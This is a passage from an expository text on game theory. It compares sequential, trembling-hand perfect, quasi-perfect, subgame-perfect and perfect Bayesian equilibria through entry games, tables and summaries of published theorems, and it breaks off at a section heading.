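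Equivalently, a strategy pair is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of completely mixed pairs converges to it and each planned move is a best reply to every pair in the sequence. In a sequential equilibrium, each planned move need only be a best reply in the limit, where mistakes have zero probability but players hold the limits of the beliefs those mistakes produced.

Sequential equilibrium and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium can differ when a player is indifferent in the limit, as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Suppose player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. Both get 1 from T with L and 0 from anything else. B with R is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by deviating alone. It is also a sequential equilibrium, because player 2 is certain of B and gets 0 from either L or R. But it isn't trembling-hand perfect,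 because L is strictly better than R for player 2 if there is any chance of T.

In the hidden entry game, perfection and sequential equilibrium give the same result. If there is any chance that player 1 enters, Yield is strictly better than Fight for player 2, so player 2 cannot plan to fight.

They also agree in the belief-dependent entry game. Suppose mistakes force player 1 to choose A with probability at least α and B with probability at least β. B is always player 1's worst move, so its probability is exactly β. If α is greater than β, entry is more likely to be by A, so player 2 plays L as often as possible and player 1 enters by A. If β is greater than α, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 stays out as often as possible and player 2 plays R as often as possible. If α and β are equal, player 2 is indifferent when player 1 tries to stay out, and may choose R with any permitted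 probability of at least 1/2. Letting the probabilities of mistakes go to zero gives every strategy pair in the table above. Selten's definition requires only that some sequence of mistakes supports the equilibrium, so a pair qualifies even if some other sequences do not support it.

To find a hidden-action game where the concepts part, we can take one of van Damme's examples, which changes only the payoffs after B:

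| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, x |

L gives player 2 a payoff of 1 whatever player 1 did, and R has an expected payoff of (1 − m)x. If x is below 1, R is never optimal and Out cannot be part of a sequential equilibrium. If x is above 1, R is optimal when player 2 is sufficiently confident of B, and Out with R is both sequential and perfect. If x is exactly 1, R is optimal only when player 2 is certain of B. That belief is consistent, since slips into A can be much rarer than slips into B, so Out with R is sequential. It is not perfect, because L is strictly better if A has any positive probability.

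Perfection therefore has an awkward discontinuity at x = 1. Out with R is perfect when x is 1.1, 1.01 or 1.001, but not when x = 1. Sequential equilibrium avoids this problem. If payoffs converge and the corresponding sequential equilibria converge too, their limit is a sequential equilibrium of the game with the limiting payoffs. However, perfection rules out planned replies like R at x = 1, which are hard to recommend because they are never better than L and sometimes worse.

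### Why the two concepts almost always agree

The case x = 1 depends on an exact tie between two of player 2's payoffs. The two concepts can differ only for exceptional payoffs of this kind. Kreps and Wilson showed that, for almost all payoffs, the two concepts allow the same outcomes and almost all sequential strategy pairs are perfect. Blume and Zame (1994), in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, strengthened this result by proving that, for any fixed tree, the perfect and sequential strategy pairs are identical for almost all payoffs.

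"Almost all" means that the exceptions all lie in a closed set of lower dimension than the space of possible payoffs. The game above has five endings and two players, so ten numbers describe its payoffs, and each version of the game is a point in ten-dimensional space. The versions in which player 2 gets the same payoff from L and R after B, for example, form a nine-dimensional slice of that space.

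The proof starts from Kreps and Wilson's result that a strategy pair is part of a sequential equilibrium if and only if it passes a version of the perfection test in which the payoffs may also tremble, as long as they converge to the true ones. Luo, Qian and Sun (2020), in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*, an extension of the earlier paper, illustrate this with a game of the same kind as van Damme's. We can apply their numbers to the case x = 1 by letting player 1 slip into A with probability ε² and into B with probability ε, and raising x to 1 + 2ε. Entry then contributes ε + ε² to player 2's expected payoff if player 2 plays L, and ε(1 + 2ε) = ε + 2ε² if player 2 plays R. R is now better for every ε > 0, and x returns to 1 as ε goes to 0.

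So perfect equilibria are limits of equilibria with mistakes when the payoffs stay fixed, while sequential equilibria also allow the payoffs to move. Blume and Zame show that the two concepts rarely differ, because polynomial equations and inequalities define all the sets involved, and such sets cannot be very irregular. Suppose the concepts differed throughout a full-dimensional region of payoffs. For each game in the region, we could then pick a sequential equilibrium that is at least some fixed distance from every perfect equilibrium. The polynomial structure lets us make this choice vary continuously over a smaller region. But each chosen equilibrium is a limit of equilibria with mistakes in nearby games. By continuity, those equilibria are also close to the ones we chose for the nearby games, which have exactly the same payoffs, and this contradicts the fixed distance.

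The theorem concerns payoffs at the endings of a tree, not the entries in a table. In the tables above, the Out row must show the same payoffs twice, because the game ends before player 2 moves. Luo and colleagues quote van Damme's warning that any nontrivial tree produces an exceptional table in this sense. Ties at the endings themselves are also more common in economic models than "almost all" suggests, since a modeller may have good reason to give a player the same payoff at two endings. However, the concepts can still agree when there are ties, as they do in the hidden entry game, which has many.

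### Mistakes by others and mistakes of one's own

Trembling-hand perfection also, oddly, requires a player who moves more than once to allow for her own future mistakes as well as her opponent's. In a game from van Damme, player 1 either hands the move to player 2 or keeps it. The right choice at that move gives (1,2) if player 2 makes it and (1,1) if player 1 does, while the wrong choice gives (0,0) in either case.

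Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by keeping the move and then choosing correctly, yet handing the move to player 2 is part of a perfect equilibrium. If player 1 would err with probability 0.02 and player 2 with probability 0.01, player 1's expected payoff is 0.99 from handing over the move and 0.98 from keeping it.

Van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984 to avoid this. Each player allows for the opponent's mistakes but assumes that she will carry out the rest of her own plan correctly. Player 1 then keeps the move, because keeping it gives a certain payoff of 1 and handing it over gives slightly less. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, but a quasi-perfect equilibrium need not be perfect, or vice versa. Jean-François Mertens found a game in which no strategy pair is both, and argued that quasi-perfection was the better concept. The two coincide in the entry games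 because no player has a later move at which to make a mistake.

The conflict again depends on ties. If the right choice by player 2 gave player 1 slightly more than 1, player 1 should hand over the move once mistakes were rare enough. If it gave slightly less, player 1 should keep the move. In *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen (2010) proved more generally that for almost all payoffs, the perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria of a tree are the same. They first show that a small change in payoffs can compensate a player for ignoring her own future mistakes, and that this change vanishes as the mistakes do. They then follow Blume and Zame's method. They later learned that John Hillas and colleagues had proved the quasi-perfect part in 2002 by another route.

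## When do the two refinements give different predictions?

Every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, so the predictions differ only when some strategy pair is subgame perfect but not a sequential equilibrium. The Out equilibria of the hidden entry game are such pairs. The belief-dependent entry game differs from that game only in its payoffs, but there the two concepts give the same predictions.

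Gonzalez Pimienta and Litan (2008), in *Conditions for Equivalence Between Sequentiality and Subgame Perfection*, looked for conditions on the game tree under which the two concepts agree whatever the payoffs. They proved one theorem about strategies and another about outcomes, where an outcome means the probability of each ending of the game. The theorems cover any finite tree with perfect recall and any number of players. Both were already in their 2005 working paper, *On the Equivalence Between Subgame Perfection and Sequentiality*.

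### Trees that guarantee the same strategies

An information set is avoidable if the players have strategies that keep play from ever reaching it once the smallest subgame containing it has begun. The term comes from González Pimienta's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Game Theory* (2007), which contains full proofs of both theorems.

Whether an information set is avoidable depends on the smallest subgame containing it. Suppose player 2 can see whether player 1 chose A or B. The point after A is not avoidable, even though player 1 can choose B, because that point starts its own subgame and play in that subgame begins there. In the hidden entry game, the smallest subgame containing player 2's information set is the whole game. The set is avoidable because player 1 can keep play away from it by staying out.

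The strategy theorem has two halves:

- If no information set with at least two moves is avoidable, then for all payoffs, the subgame-perfect strategy pairs are exactly those that form part of a sequential equilibrium.
- If some information set with at least two moves is avoidable, then for some payoffs, a subgame-perfect strategy pair is not part of any sequential equilibrium.

Information sets with only one move don't count, because a player can't choose badly there.

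The proof of the first half starts with a subgame-perfect equilibrium and gives it consistent beliefs, which always exist by the same convergence argument as in the existence proof.

Suppose a player could gain an amount g at an information set h by changing her plan from there on. Since h is not avoidable, play reaches it with some positive probability p within its smallest subgame. As the previous section showed, her belief at h matches the probabilities within that subgame, so her change of plan would raise her expected payoff in the subgame by p × g. But the strategies are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so no such gain exists. Her plan is optimal at h, and the same argument applies at every other information set where a player has a choice.

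For the second half, we need payoffs that make the concepts differ. Let h be an avoidable information set and c any move there. Give every player 0 at all endings that follow c and 1 at all other endings. At h, c gives 0 and any other move gives 1, so c is not optimal under any belief, and no sequential equilibrium includes it. Now consider strategies that keep play away from h but choose c if play reaches it. Everyone gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, so nobody can gain by deviating. Nobody can gain in a subgame that doesn't contain h either, because all its endings have the same payoffs. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect.

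González Pimienta applies this recipe to the tree of our entry games, with G and H as player 2's replies:

| | H | G |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Out with H is subgame perfect, because player 1 gets 1 from staying out and would get 0 from entering. It is not a sequential equilibrium, because H gives player 2 less than G after either kind of entry. Out with G is a sequential equilibrium, since player 1 then gets 1 from every move. Player 1 can therefore stay out under both concepts, which differ only in what player 2 would do if player 1 entered.

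If we lower both players' payoffs after Out to 0, the disagreement becomes more serious. Out with H is still subgame perfect and gives both players 0. In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 plays G, so player 1 enters and both get 1.

### Trees that guarantee the same outcomes

In some trees, the two refinements can allow different strategies but never different outcomes. Suppose player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 does not see the choice. Player 2 then chooses Stop or Go. Stop ends the game and gives her 2. After Go, still without knowing player 1's choice, she chooses L, which gives her 1, or R, which gives her 0. Player 1 gets 1 from U and 0 from D, whatever player 2 does.

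Player 1 chooses U, and player 2 stops, because 2 is the most she can get. Her plan for after Go doesn't affect her payoff, so Stop with a plan of R is part of a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 chose U or D, so no subgame can start after Go. But the plan is not sequentially rational, since L gives her 1 more than R under any belief. A sequential equilibrium needs Stop with a plan of L. The payoffs are (1,2) with either plan.

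Changing the payoffs cannot make the two refinements predict different outcomes here. In a Nash equilibrium, player 2 compares Stop with every complete plan, including Go followed by L. A bad plan for later can't deter her from choosing Go, because she can switch to Go and change the plan together. Her plan could affect the outcome only if it deterred someone else.

We therefore need to know who can avoid an information set. Start with strategies that reach the set with positive probability within its smallest subgame. A player can avoid the set if, for some such strategies, she could bring that probability down to zero by changing one of her own moves. The outcome theorem again has two halves:

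- Suppose that, for every avoidable information set with at least two moves, only the player who moves there can avoid it. Then the two concepts allow the same outcomes for all payoffs.
- If a different player can avoid such a set, then for some payoffs the two concepts allow different outcomes, and the players' expected payoffs differ too.

To prove the first half, we replace suboptimal plans one at a time. Suppose that, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with consistent beliefs, player 2 plans a suboptimal move at an information set h. By the argument for the strategy theorem, play does not reach h within the smallest subgame containing it. Only player 2 can avoid h, so her own earlier moves must keep play away from it, whatever player 1 does. We can therefore replace her plan at h with an optimal one without changing the outcome.

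This repair does not spoil player 1's plans elsewhere. Suppose player 1 has a choice at an information set k with the same smallest subgame as h. Only player 1's own moves can keep play from reaching k, so player 1's belief at k is the one Bayes' rule would give if player 1 headed for k while player 2 kept to her strategy. At every point in k that player 1 thinks possible, player 2 has followed her strategy so far, and that strategy never leads to h. The repair therefore changes neither player 1's belief at k nor the expected payoff of any move there. If k has a different smallest subgame, play from k either cannot reach h or must first enter the subgame containing h, where player 2's strategy again keeps play away from h.

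Player 2's beliefs don't depend on her strategy, because she remembers what she has done. We can therefore correct her strategy by working backward from her last information sets, and then do the same for player 1. The tree is finite, so this process ends, and it yields a sequential equilibrium with the original outcome.

For the second half, suppose that player 1 can avoid an information set where player 2 moves, and let f be one of player 2's moves there. Both players get 0 if player 1 avoids the set or player 2 chooses f, and both get 1 if player 2 chooses anything else. If other moves lie on the way to the set, choose payoffs that make the players want to continue toward it. Then there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which player 1 avoids the set because player 2 plans to choose f, and both get 0. In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 would never choose f, so player 1 lets play reach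 the set and both expect more than 0. The simplest case is the game above with payoffs of (0,0) after Out.

González Pimienta warns against using definite beliefs to explain why the two refinements agree in Stop or Go. Player 2's beliefs there are definite because she learns nothing between her two moves, so she must believe the same thing after Go as before it. But giving a later information set to a third player can break the agreement without making beliefs any less definite. Suppose that player 3 chooses between L and R, knowing only that player 2 chose Go. Player 3's belief about U and D is as definite as player 2's was. Let player 2 get 1 from Stop, 2 from Go and L, and 0 from Go and R, and let player 3 get 1 from L and 0 from R. Stop with R is subgame perfect, because the empty threat of R now comes from another player and deters player 2 from choosing Go. In a sequential equilibrium,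 player 3 would play L, so player 2 chooses Go.

Neither theorem depends much on consistency. González Pimienta shows that both remain true if we replace sequential equilibrium with a version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that requires optimal moves everywhere but applies Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches within the smallest subgame containing them. The bad moves in the two constructions are bad under every belief, so excluding them does not require a stricter rule about beliefs.

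### What player 2 observes

The theorems give quick answers for the kinds of observation described at the start.

| What player 2 knows when moving | Who can avoid one of player 2's information sets? | Same strategies for all payoffs? | Same outcomes for all payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact move | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| A noisy signal that can take any value after any move | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
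| Nothing, but player 2 can stop before moving again | Only player 2 | No | Yes |
| That player 1 has entered, but not how | Player 1 | No | No |

If player 2 sees the exact move, each of her information sets is a single node that starts its own subgame. Subgame perfection then requires every reply to be optimal, so sequential equilibrium imposes no further restriction.

If player 2 sees nothing and player 1 has to choose one of the moves, play always reaches player 2's only information set. The whole game is the only subgame, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, and by the strategy theorem every Nash equilibrium is also sequential. The two concepts therefore agree, but a poor Nash equilibrium can satisfy both. In the previous section's example, where both players get 1 from T with L and 0 from everything else, B with R is both subgame perfect and sequential.

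A noisy signal works the same way if every signal can follow every move. If the lamp in the card game shows the wrong colour one time in ten, player 1 can make a red light unlikely by laying a black card, but can't rule it out. Play reaches both of player 2's information sets with positive probability whatever player 1 does, so every Nash equilibrium is sequential.

This argument works for an error of any size except zero. If the lamp never showed red for a black card, player 1 could avoid the information set for red light by laying a black card. Player 2 still couldn't tell a heart from a diamond after seeing red, so no subgame would start there, and the concepts could disagree about outcomes. The same is true if player 2 sees the card's colour directly. However noisy the signal about the kind of entry is, it also doesn't guarantee agreement if player 1 can stay out and end the game before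 any signal appears.

When a player has an outside option, the two refinements can disagree even without unusual payoffs. If we changed each final payoff in the hidden entry game by any amount less than 0.5, Out with Fight would still be subgame perfect and A with Yield would still be the only sequential equilibrium. Sequential and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium differ only for exceptional payoffs, so they are much closer to each other than either is to subgame perfection.

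González Pimienta applies the theorems to several economic models with many players. In Besley and Coate's 1997 model of representative democracy, citizens first decide whether to stand for office, then vote on the list of candidates, and the winner chooses a policy. The model has many subgame-perfect equilibria, with very different numbers of candidates. The stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, rules out none of them, because everyone sees the result of each stage before the next begins, which means no information set is avoidable.

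Fudenberg and Levine noticed in 1983 that sequential equilibrium adds nothing to subgame perfection in finite games of this general form, where players act at the same time within each period and then see what everyone did. A later banking model by Adão and Temzelides has a similar property. Its players first choose whether to deposit money in a bank, and those who turn out to be patient then choose whether to withdraw early. In one symmetric equilibrium everybody deposits and reports truthfully, and in another nobody uses the bank. Adão and Temzelides proved separately that both are sequential, which also follows from the structure of the game tree.

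The theorems also help in designing rules. Moore and Repullo studied mechanisms, which are sets of rules that a planner writes so that the players' equilibrium choices produce a desired result. If a finite mechanism produces the result in subgame-perfect equilibrium and its tree has no avoidable information sets, it also produces the result in sequential equilibrium. González-Pimienta and Litan note that if the tree does have an avoidable information set, the two equilibrium concepts can give different predictions for some player preferences.

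### A test for games in which player 1 moves once

Even when a tree fails the theorems' conditions, the two refinements can still agree for particular payoffs, as they do in the belief-dependent entry game. To find which payoffs make them differ, we consider games in which player 1 moves once and player 2 learns only which group the move belongs to before replying once. In the entry games, A and B form one group, while Out forms its own and ends the game.

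In these games, a Nash equilibrium is part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when player 2's planned reply to every unreached group is optimal under some belief about the moves in that group.

The condition is necessary because sequential rationality requires it. It is also sufficient, since we can give player 2 a belief at each unreached group that makes her planned reply optimal. At the groups that play reaches, her belief comes from Bayes' rule, and her reply is already optimal because the strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

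We then find slips that produce these beliefs by the same method as in the belief-dependent entry game. Player 1 slips into each move with a small probability proportional to player 2's belief in it, and much more rarely into a move that player 2 thinks impossible. Larionov (2024) uses slips of these two sizes in *Lecture # 7*, from a game theory course, to justify every belief he needs after an outside option. Each move belongs to only one group, so we can choose the slips for one group without changing the beliefs at another.

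Pimienta (2009), in *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments*, explains more generally why beliefs are so unrestricted here. Restrictions can arise when the same unplanned move is on the way to two different points, because the probability of that move then affects the probability of reaching both. This can't happen if player 1 moves only once and chance does not move, because a different move then leads to each of player 2's points.

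Instead of searching through every belief, we can check for dominance. A reply is optimal under some belief exactly when no other reply, or mixture of replies, gives player 2 strictly more against every move in the group. Battigalli (2026) calls this the Wald-Pearce lemma in *Justifiability and Dominance*. David Pearce proved it for games in 1984, and Abraham Wald had found a related result in statistics in the 1940s.

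Suppose that player 2 has three replies to entry, with these payoffs for her in an example taken from Battigalli:

| Player 2's reply | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 2 |

Neither a nor b is always better than c, but a lottery that picks a or b with equal probability gives player 2 an expected payoff of 2.5 after either move, so it strictly dominates c. If player 2 assigns probability p to B, her expected payoff is 4 − 3p from a and 1 + 3p from b. For every p, at least one of these is 2.5 or more, so c is never optimal. If player 1 gets 0 from staying out, −1 from entering when player 2 plays c, and 1 from entering otherwise, then Out with c is subgame perfect but not sequential.

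The proof of the lemma compares two numbers. Let D be player 2's expected payoff gain from switching from c to some lottery over replies.

1. For each belief, find the lottery with the largest D. Then choose the belief that makes this largest gain as small as possible. The reply c is optimal under some belief exactly when the resulting number is 0 or less.
2. For each lottery, find the move by player 1 that gives the smallest D. Then choose the lottery that makes this smallest gain as large as possible. The reply c escapes strict dominance exactly when the resulting number is 0 or less.
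3. For a given lottery, D under a belief is an average of its values after the individual moves. It is therefore smallest when the belief is certain of one move, and the second number doesn't change if we let beliefs range over all probabilities.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the two numbers are then equal. So one is 0 or less exactly when the other is.

In the example, both numbers are 0.5. Player 2 can always gain at least 0.5 by giving up c, and when she thinks A and B are equally likely, she can't gain more.

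The hidden entry game is simpler. Yield gives player 2 a strictly higher payoff than Fight at both A and B, so the equilibria in which player 1 plays Out are not sequential. They are Nash and subgame perfect only because Fight and Yield give player 2 the same payoff when player 1 stays out.

In the belief-dependent entry game, L is better for player 2 after A and R is better after B, so neither reply is dominated, even by a mixture. Player 2 can therefore plan to play R, and the Out equilibria survive.

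Subgame perfection applies the same test only to groups of one move. After such a move, player 2 knows exactly what player 1 did, so a subgame starts there, and her reply passes if no other reply gives her more. Sequential equilibrium applies the test to groups of every size, so in the game with three ways to enter, only sequential equilibrium ruled out the threat to fight after B or C.

Even if each reply in a mixture is optimal under some belief, we have to test the mixture itself. As Battigalli shows, a mixed reply is optimal only if every reply it uses is optimal under the same belief. Suppose that one reply gives player 2 payoffs of 3 after A and 0 after B, another gives 0 and 3, and a third gives 2 after either. The first is optimal if A is likely enough, and the second if B is. But an equal mixture of the two gives only 1.5 after either move, so the third strictly dominates it and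 player 2 cannot plan it in a sequential equilibrium.

The test uses only player 2's payoffs. It therefore can't distinguish a threat that rests on a sensible belief from one that rests on a strange one. Larionov gives an entry game in which the belief is fairly sensible:

| | Yield | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1.5, 4 | 1.5, 4 |
| P | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| U | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |

Fight is better for player 2 after U and worse after P, so it passes the test. It is optimal when she thinks U is at least as likely as P, so Out with Fight is a sequential equilibrium. She has some reason to suspect U, because it is player 1's best move against an opponent who yields. The threat in the belief-dependent game passes in the same way, but there she has to suspect B, which is always worse for player 1 than staying out.

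Sequential equilibrium can also allow a threat that is optimal only under a very extreme belief. If player 2's payoff from R after B in the belief-dependent game is lowered from 1 to 0.01, R is optimal only if she is more than 99% sure that player 1 chose B. Out with R is still a sequential equilibrium.

The test can be too lenient if chance determines part of what is hidden. In another of Larionov's examples, neither player sees the result of a fair coin toss. Player 1 can stop, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can choose a safe reply, which gives each player 2, or a gamble, which gives (1,0) after heads and (0,3) after tails.

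The gamble is not strictly dominated, because player 2 prefers it after tails. If she plans to gamble, player 1 expects only 0.5 from continuing and so stops. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium but not a sequential one. Player 1 cannot see the coin, so continuing by mistake leaves the odds unchanged, as in Cao and Dang's example, and player 2 must still think heads and tails equally likely. She then expects 1.5 from the gamble, less than the 2 she gets from the safe reply. Gambling would be optimal only if she thought tails at least twice as likely as heads.

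## Which beliefs about an unseen move are allowed?

In the coin-toss game, player 2 could defend the gamble by claiming that player 1 must have continued because the coin landed tails. This would be an odd belief, since player 1 never saw the coin. Sequential equilibrium rules it out, but a simpler, popular concept allows it.

A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule at every information set that equilibrium play reaches. At all other information sets, a player may believe anything. The concept is easy to apply because it doesn't require constructing a sequence of slips. It also rules out Fight in the hidden entry game, where Fight is worse than Yield under every belief. Bonanno, who calls it weak sequential equilibrium, counts the elimination of strictly dominated choices among its merits, but warns that some weak equilibria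 are not even subgame perfect.

### Splitting the entry decision in two

Suppose that player 1 in the belief-dependent entry game first chooses between In and Out, and chooses between A and B only after In. Player 2 still sees only that player 1 has entered. The payoffs and the possible outcomes are the same as before, and it is debatable whether this is a different game at all. But the tree now has a proper subgame, which starts after In:

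| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

A is better than B for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to A is L. The subgame therefore has only one Nash equilibrium, A with L. It gives player 1 a payoff of 3, which is more than the 2 from staying out, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium player 1 enters and chooses A.

In a different assessment, player 1 stays out but plans to choose A after In. Player 2 plans R and, on seeing entry, would be certain that player 1 had chosen B. Out is optimal because entering gives player 1 at most 1 against R. Planning A is also optimal, because after In, A would give player 1 1 and B would give 0. R is optimal for player 2 given certainty of B. Play never reaches player 2's information set, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict the belief there. The assessment is therefore a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium,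 but it isn't subgame perfect, because in the subgame player 2 would do better to answer A with L.

Player 2's belief contradicts player 1's plan. In equilibrium, player 2 knows that player 1 would choose A after In, yet when she sees In, she is certain that player 1 chose B.

Consistency rules out this contradiction. Let player 1 slip into In with a small probability i, and then choose A with probability a. Play reaches the point after A with probability ia and the point after B with probability i(1 − a), so player 2's belief in A is

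ia / (ia + i(1 − a)) = a.

The probability of In cancels, however small it is, so player 2's belief that player 1 chose A equals a. As the probability of slips goes to zero, a approaches the planned probability of A, and so does her belief. For example, if player 1 enters by mistake once in a thousand times and then picks B by mistake once in a hundred, player 2 should be 99% sure of A after seeing entry. In the limit she is certain of A and plays L, so player 1 enters.

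With a single move, player 1 could choose A or B through separate mistakes, and the probabilities of those mistakes could have any ratio. With two moves, both paths to player 2 begin with the same mistake, so their relative probability depends only on player 1's plan for the second move.

Consistency requires player 2's belief to match player 1's plan, but the plan need not be sensible. Suppose player 1 gets 3 if player 2 plays L and 1 if player 2 plays R, after either A or B, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. Player 1 is then indifferent between A and B. In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 stays out but plans to play B after entering, and player 2 is certain of B and plays R. In another, player 1 enters and plays A, and player 2 is certain of A and plays L.

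### When any belief is consistent

If player 1 moves only once, player 2 replies once and chance does not move, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium coincide. An analyst can then use the weak concept, which is simpler. As the previous section showed, any belief at an unreached information set is consistent in such a game, because player 1's slips can be made proportional to player 2's beliefs. At the information sets that play reaches, the slips become negligible next to the planned moves, so the beliefs converge to those given by Bayes' rule.

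The result fails if player 1 has an earlier move that leads to several of player 2's points, as In does. It also fails if chance makes a move that player 1 cannot see, as in the coin-toss game. Consistency restricts player 2's belief in both cases, but the weak concept does not.

### Can a single conjecture explain a surprise?

When play reaches an information set that it should never reach in equilibrium, the player there has to conclude that somebody has deviated. A belief is structurally consistent if it follows by Bayes' rule from a single alternative set of strategies that reaches the information set with positive probability. Kreps and Wilson claimed that every consistent belief has this property, but Kreps and Ramey found a counterexample.

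A game tree in Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) shows how the claim can fail. Players 1 and 2 each plan to stop, and neither sees what the other does. Player 3 moves if at least one of them continues, and learns only that. Suppose players 1 and 2 each continue by mistake, independently, with probability ε. Then player 1 alone continues with probability ε(1 − ε), as does player 2 alone, and both continue with probability ε². In the limit as ε goes to 0, player 3 believes that exactly one of them continued and that each is equally likely to be the one who did.

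Suppose player 3 believes that exactly one of players 1 and 2 continued, and that it could have been either. No single conjecture produces this belief. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 continue under a conjecture. Since either player might have continued, p and q must both be positive. But then pq, the probability that both continued, is also positive, so player 3 cannot rule that out.

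Kreps and Ramey also found a conflict with sequential rationality, which requires players to assume that everybody will follow the equilibrium from now on. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) illustrates the conflict with a game in which player 2 moves between players 1 and 3. Chance decides which of those two moves first, and nobody learns the result. Player 2 gets to move only if the first player unexpectedly continues. Player 2 can then guess the order, for a payoff of 3 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass the move on, for a payoff of 2 if the last player behaves as planned. Passing is optimal when player 2 gives each order a probability of at least 1/3. To justify such a belief with a single conjecture, player 2 must suppose that players 1 and 3 each continue with positive probability, however small. But one of them has yet to move, and sequential rationality requires player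 2 to assume that this player will certainly not continue.

Both difficulties disappear if a player may mix several conjectures. Player 3 in Watson's tree can think it equally likely that only player 1 departed from the plan and that only player 2 did. Milchtaich proves that every consistent belief is a weighted average of such explanations, each with no more unplanned moves than necessary. But the mixture correlates the players' moves, so evidence that player 1 continued is also evidence that player 2 did not, although the two chose independently. Kreps and Ramey observed that anyone who accepts this correlation may also find other kinds reasonable, including some that consistency forbids.

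With only two players and perfect recall, the original claim is true. Take any sequence of slips that generates a consistent belief for player 2. At each step in the sequence, discard every plan in player 1's mixed strategy that could not lead to player 2's information set, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This multiplies the probability of every point in the set by the same number, so player 2's belief does not change. The rescaled strategies have a limit as the slips vanish, and this limit is a single conjecture about player 1 that produces the belief.

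Structural consistency does not guarantee subgame perfection. In the two-move entry game, player 2's certainty of B is structurally consistent, because a conjecture that player 1 switched to In and then B would justify it. But the equilibrium this belief supports is not subgame perfect.

### Rules that do without slips

Economists would like a rule that excludes such beliefs without having to construct sequences of slips, but they have not settled on one. Battigalli (2026) writes in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that theorists have proposed several conditions and that it isn't obvious how to define the right one.

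Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, gave the standard definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium for one class of games. In these games, chance first gives each player a private type, drawn independently. The players then act in stages, and everyone sees all the actions after each stage. A player's action may change the others' beliefs about that player's type, but not about anyone else's, because players cannot signal what they do not know. Beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule where it applies and treat the types as independent.

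What is hidden in these games is a type, so the definition doesn't cover the entry games. Fudenberg and Tirole also had a version for general trees, which Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, restate as two conditions on a common system of conditional probabilities:

1. From every point in the tree, even one that play should not reach, the next move has its planned probability.
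2. If a player makes the same move at two points that the player cannot tell apart, the move does not change the relative likelihood of those points.

The first condition rules out the belief that player 1 chose B in the two-move entry game, because player 1 plans A after In. The second rules out the gamble in the coin-toss game, because player 1 continues without knowing how the coin landed.

Watson's condition, plain consistency, treats a belief as a probability distribution over complete strategies, including those of chance. Suppose a player initially regards two parts of the strategies as independent, then learns something separate about each. The player should update each part separately. Even if what the player learned about one part had probability zero, the player must still use Bayes' rule for the other part whenever it applies there.

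In the two-move entry game, player 1's strategy has two parts, the choice between In and Out and the plan for A or B. When player 1 unexpectedly chooses In, player 2 learns nothing about the second part, so she must still believe that player 1 would choose A. In another of Watson's examples, player 2 mixes among three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 learns that player 1 has done something unexpected and that player 2 did not take the first action. Whatever player 3 now believes about player 1, he must assign player 2's other two actions probabilities of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and 0.6/0.8 = 3/4.

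Watson proves that even a moderate version of plain consistency, combined with sequential rationality, implies subgame perfection. At the start, all players expect the equilibrium strategies. On the way to a subgame they may learn surprising things about earlier moves, but they learn nothing about play inside the subgame, so they still expect the equilibrium strategies there. Each player's plan in the subgame is therefore optimal against the others' equilibrium strategies, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame.

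The condition matters for the many papers in which one player decides what another will learn. In Watson's simplest example, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and player 1 does not know which. Player 1 picks an experiment, and player 2 sees both the experiment and its result before choosing action 0 or action 1. Action 0 gives player 2 a payoff of 0, while action 1 gives 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 wants player 2 to choose action 1 in either state.

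Player 2 is willing to choose action 1 if the probability of state 1 is at least 2/3. Player 1's best experiment always gives result 1 in state 1 and gives it half the time in state 0. After result 1, the probability of state 1 is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, which is just enough. Player 2 therefore chooses action 1 three-quarters of the time. If the experiment fully revealed the state, Player 2 would choose action 1 only half the time.

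But there is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which player 1 picks the fully revealing experiment. If player 1 instead picked the better experiment and it gave result 1, player 2 would become certain that the state was 0 and choose action 0. Player 2 would be treating the choice of experiment as evidence about a state that player 1 had never observed, and concluding the opposite of what the result supports. Plain consistency excludes this belief, and player 1 chooses the better experiment in every equilibrium that meets this condition.

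Researchers often exclude such beliefs without saying so. Watson looked at ten articles with games of this general kind published in five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One did not formally define the version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium it used, and seven, including one of his own, did not analyse the full game.

### Mistakes with a common cause

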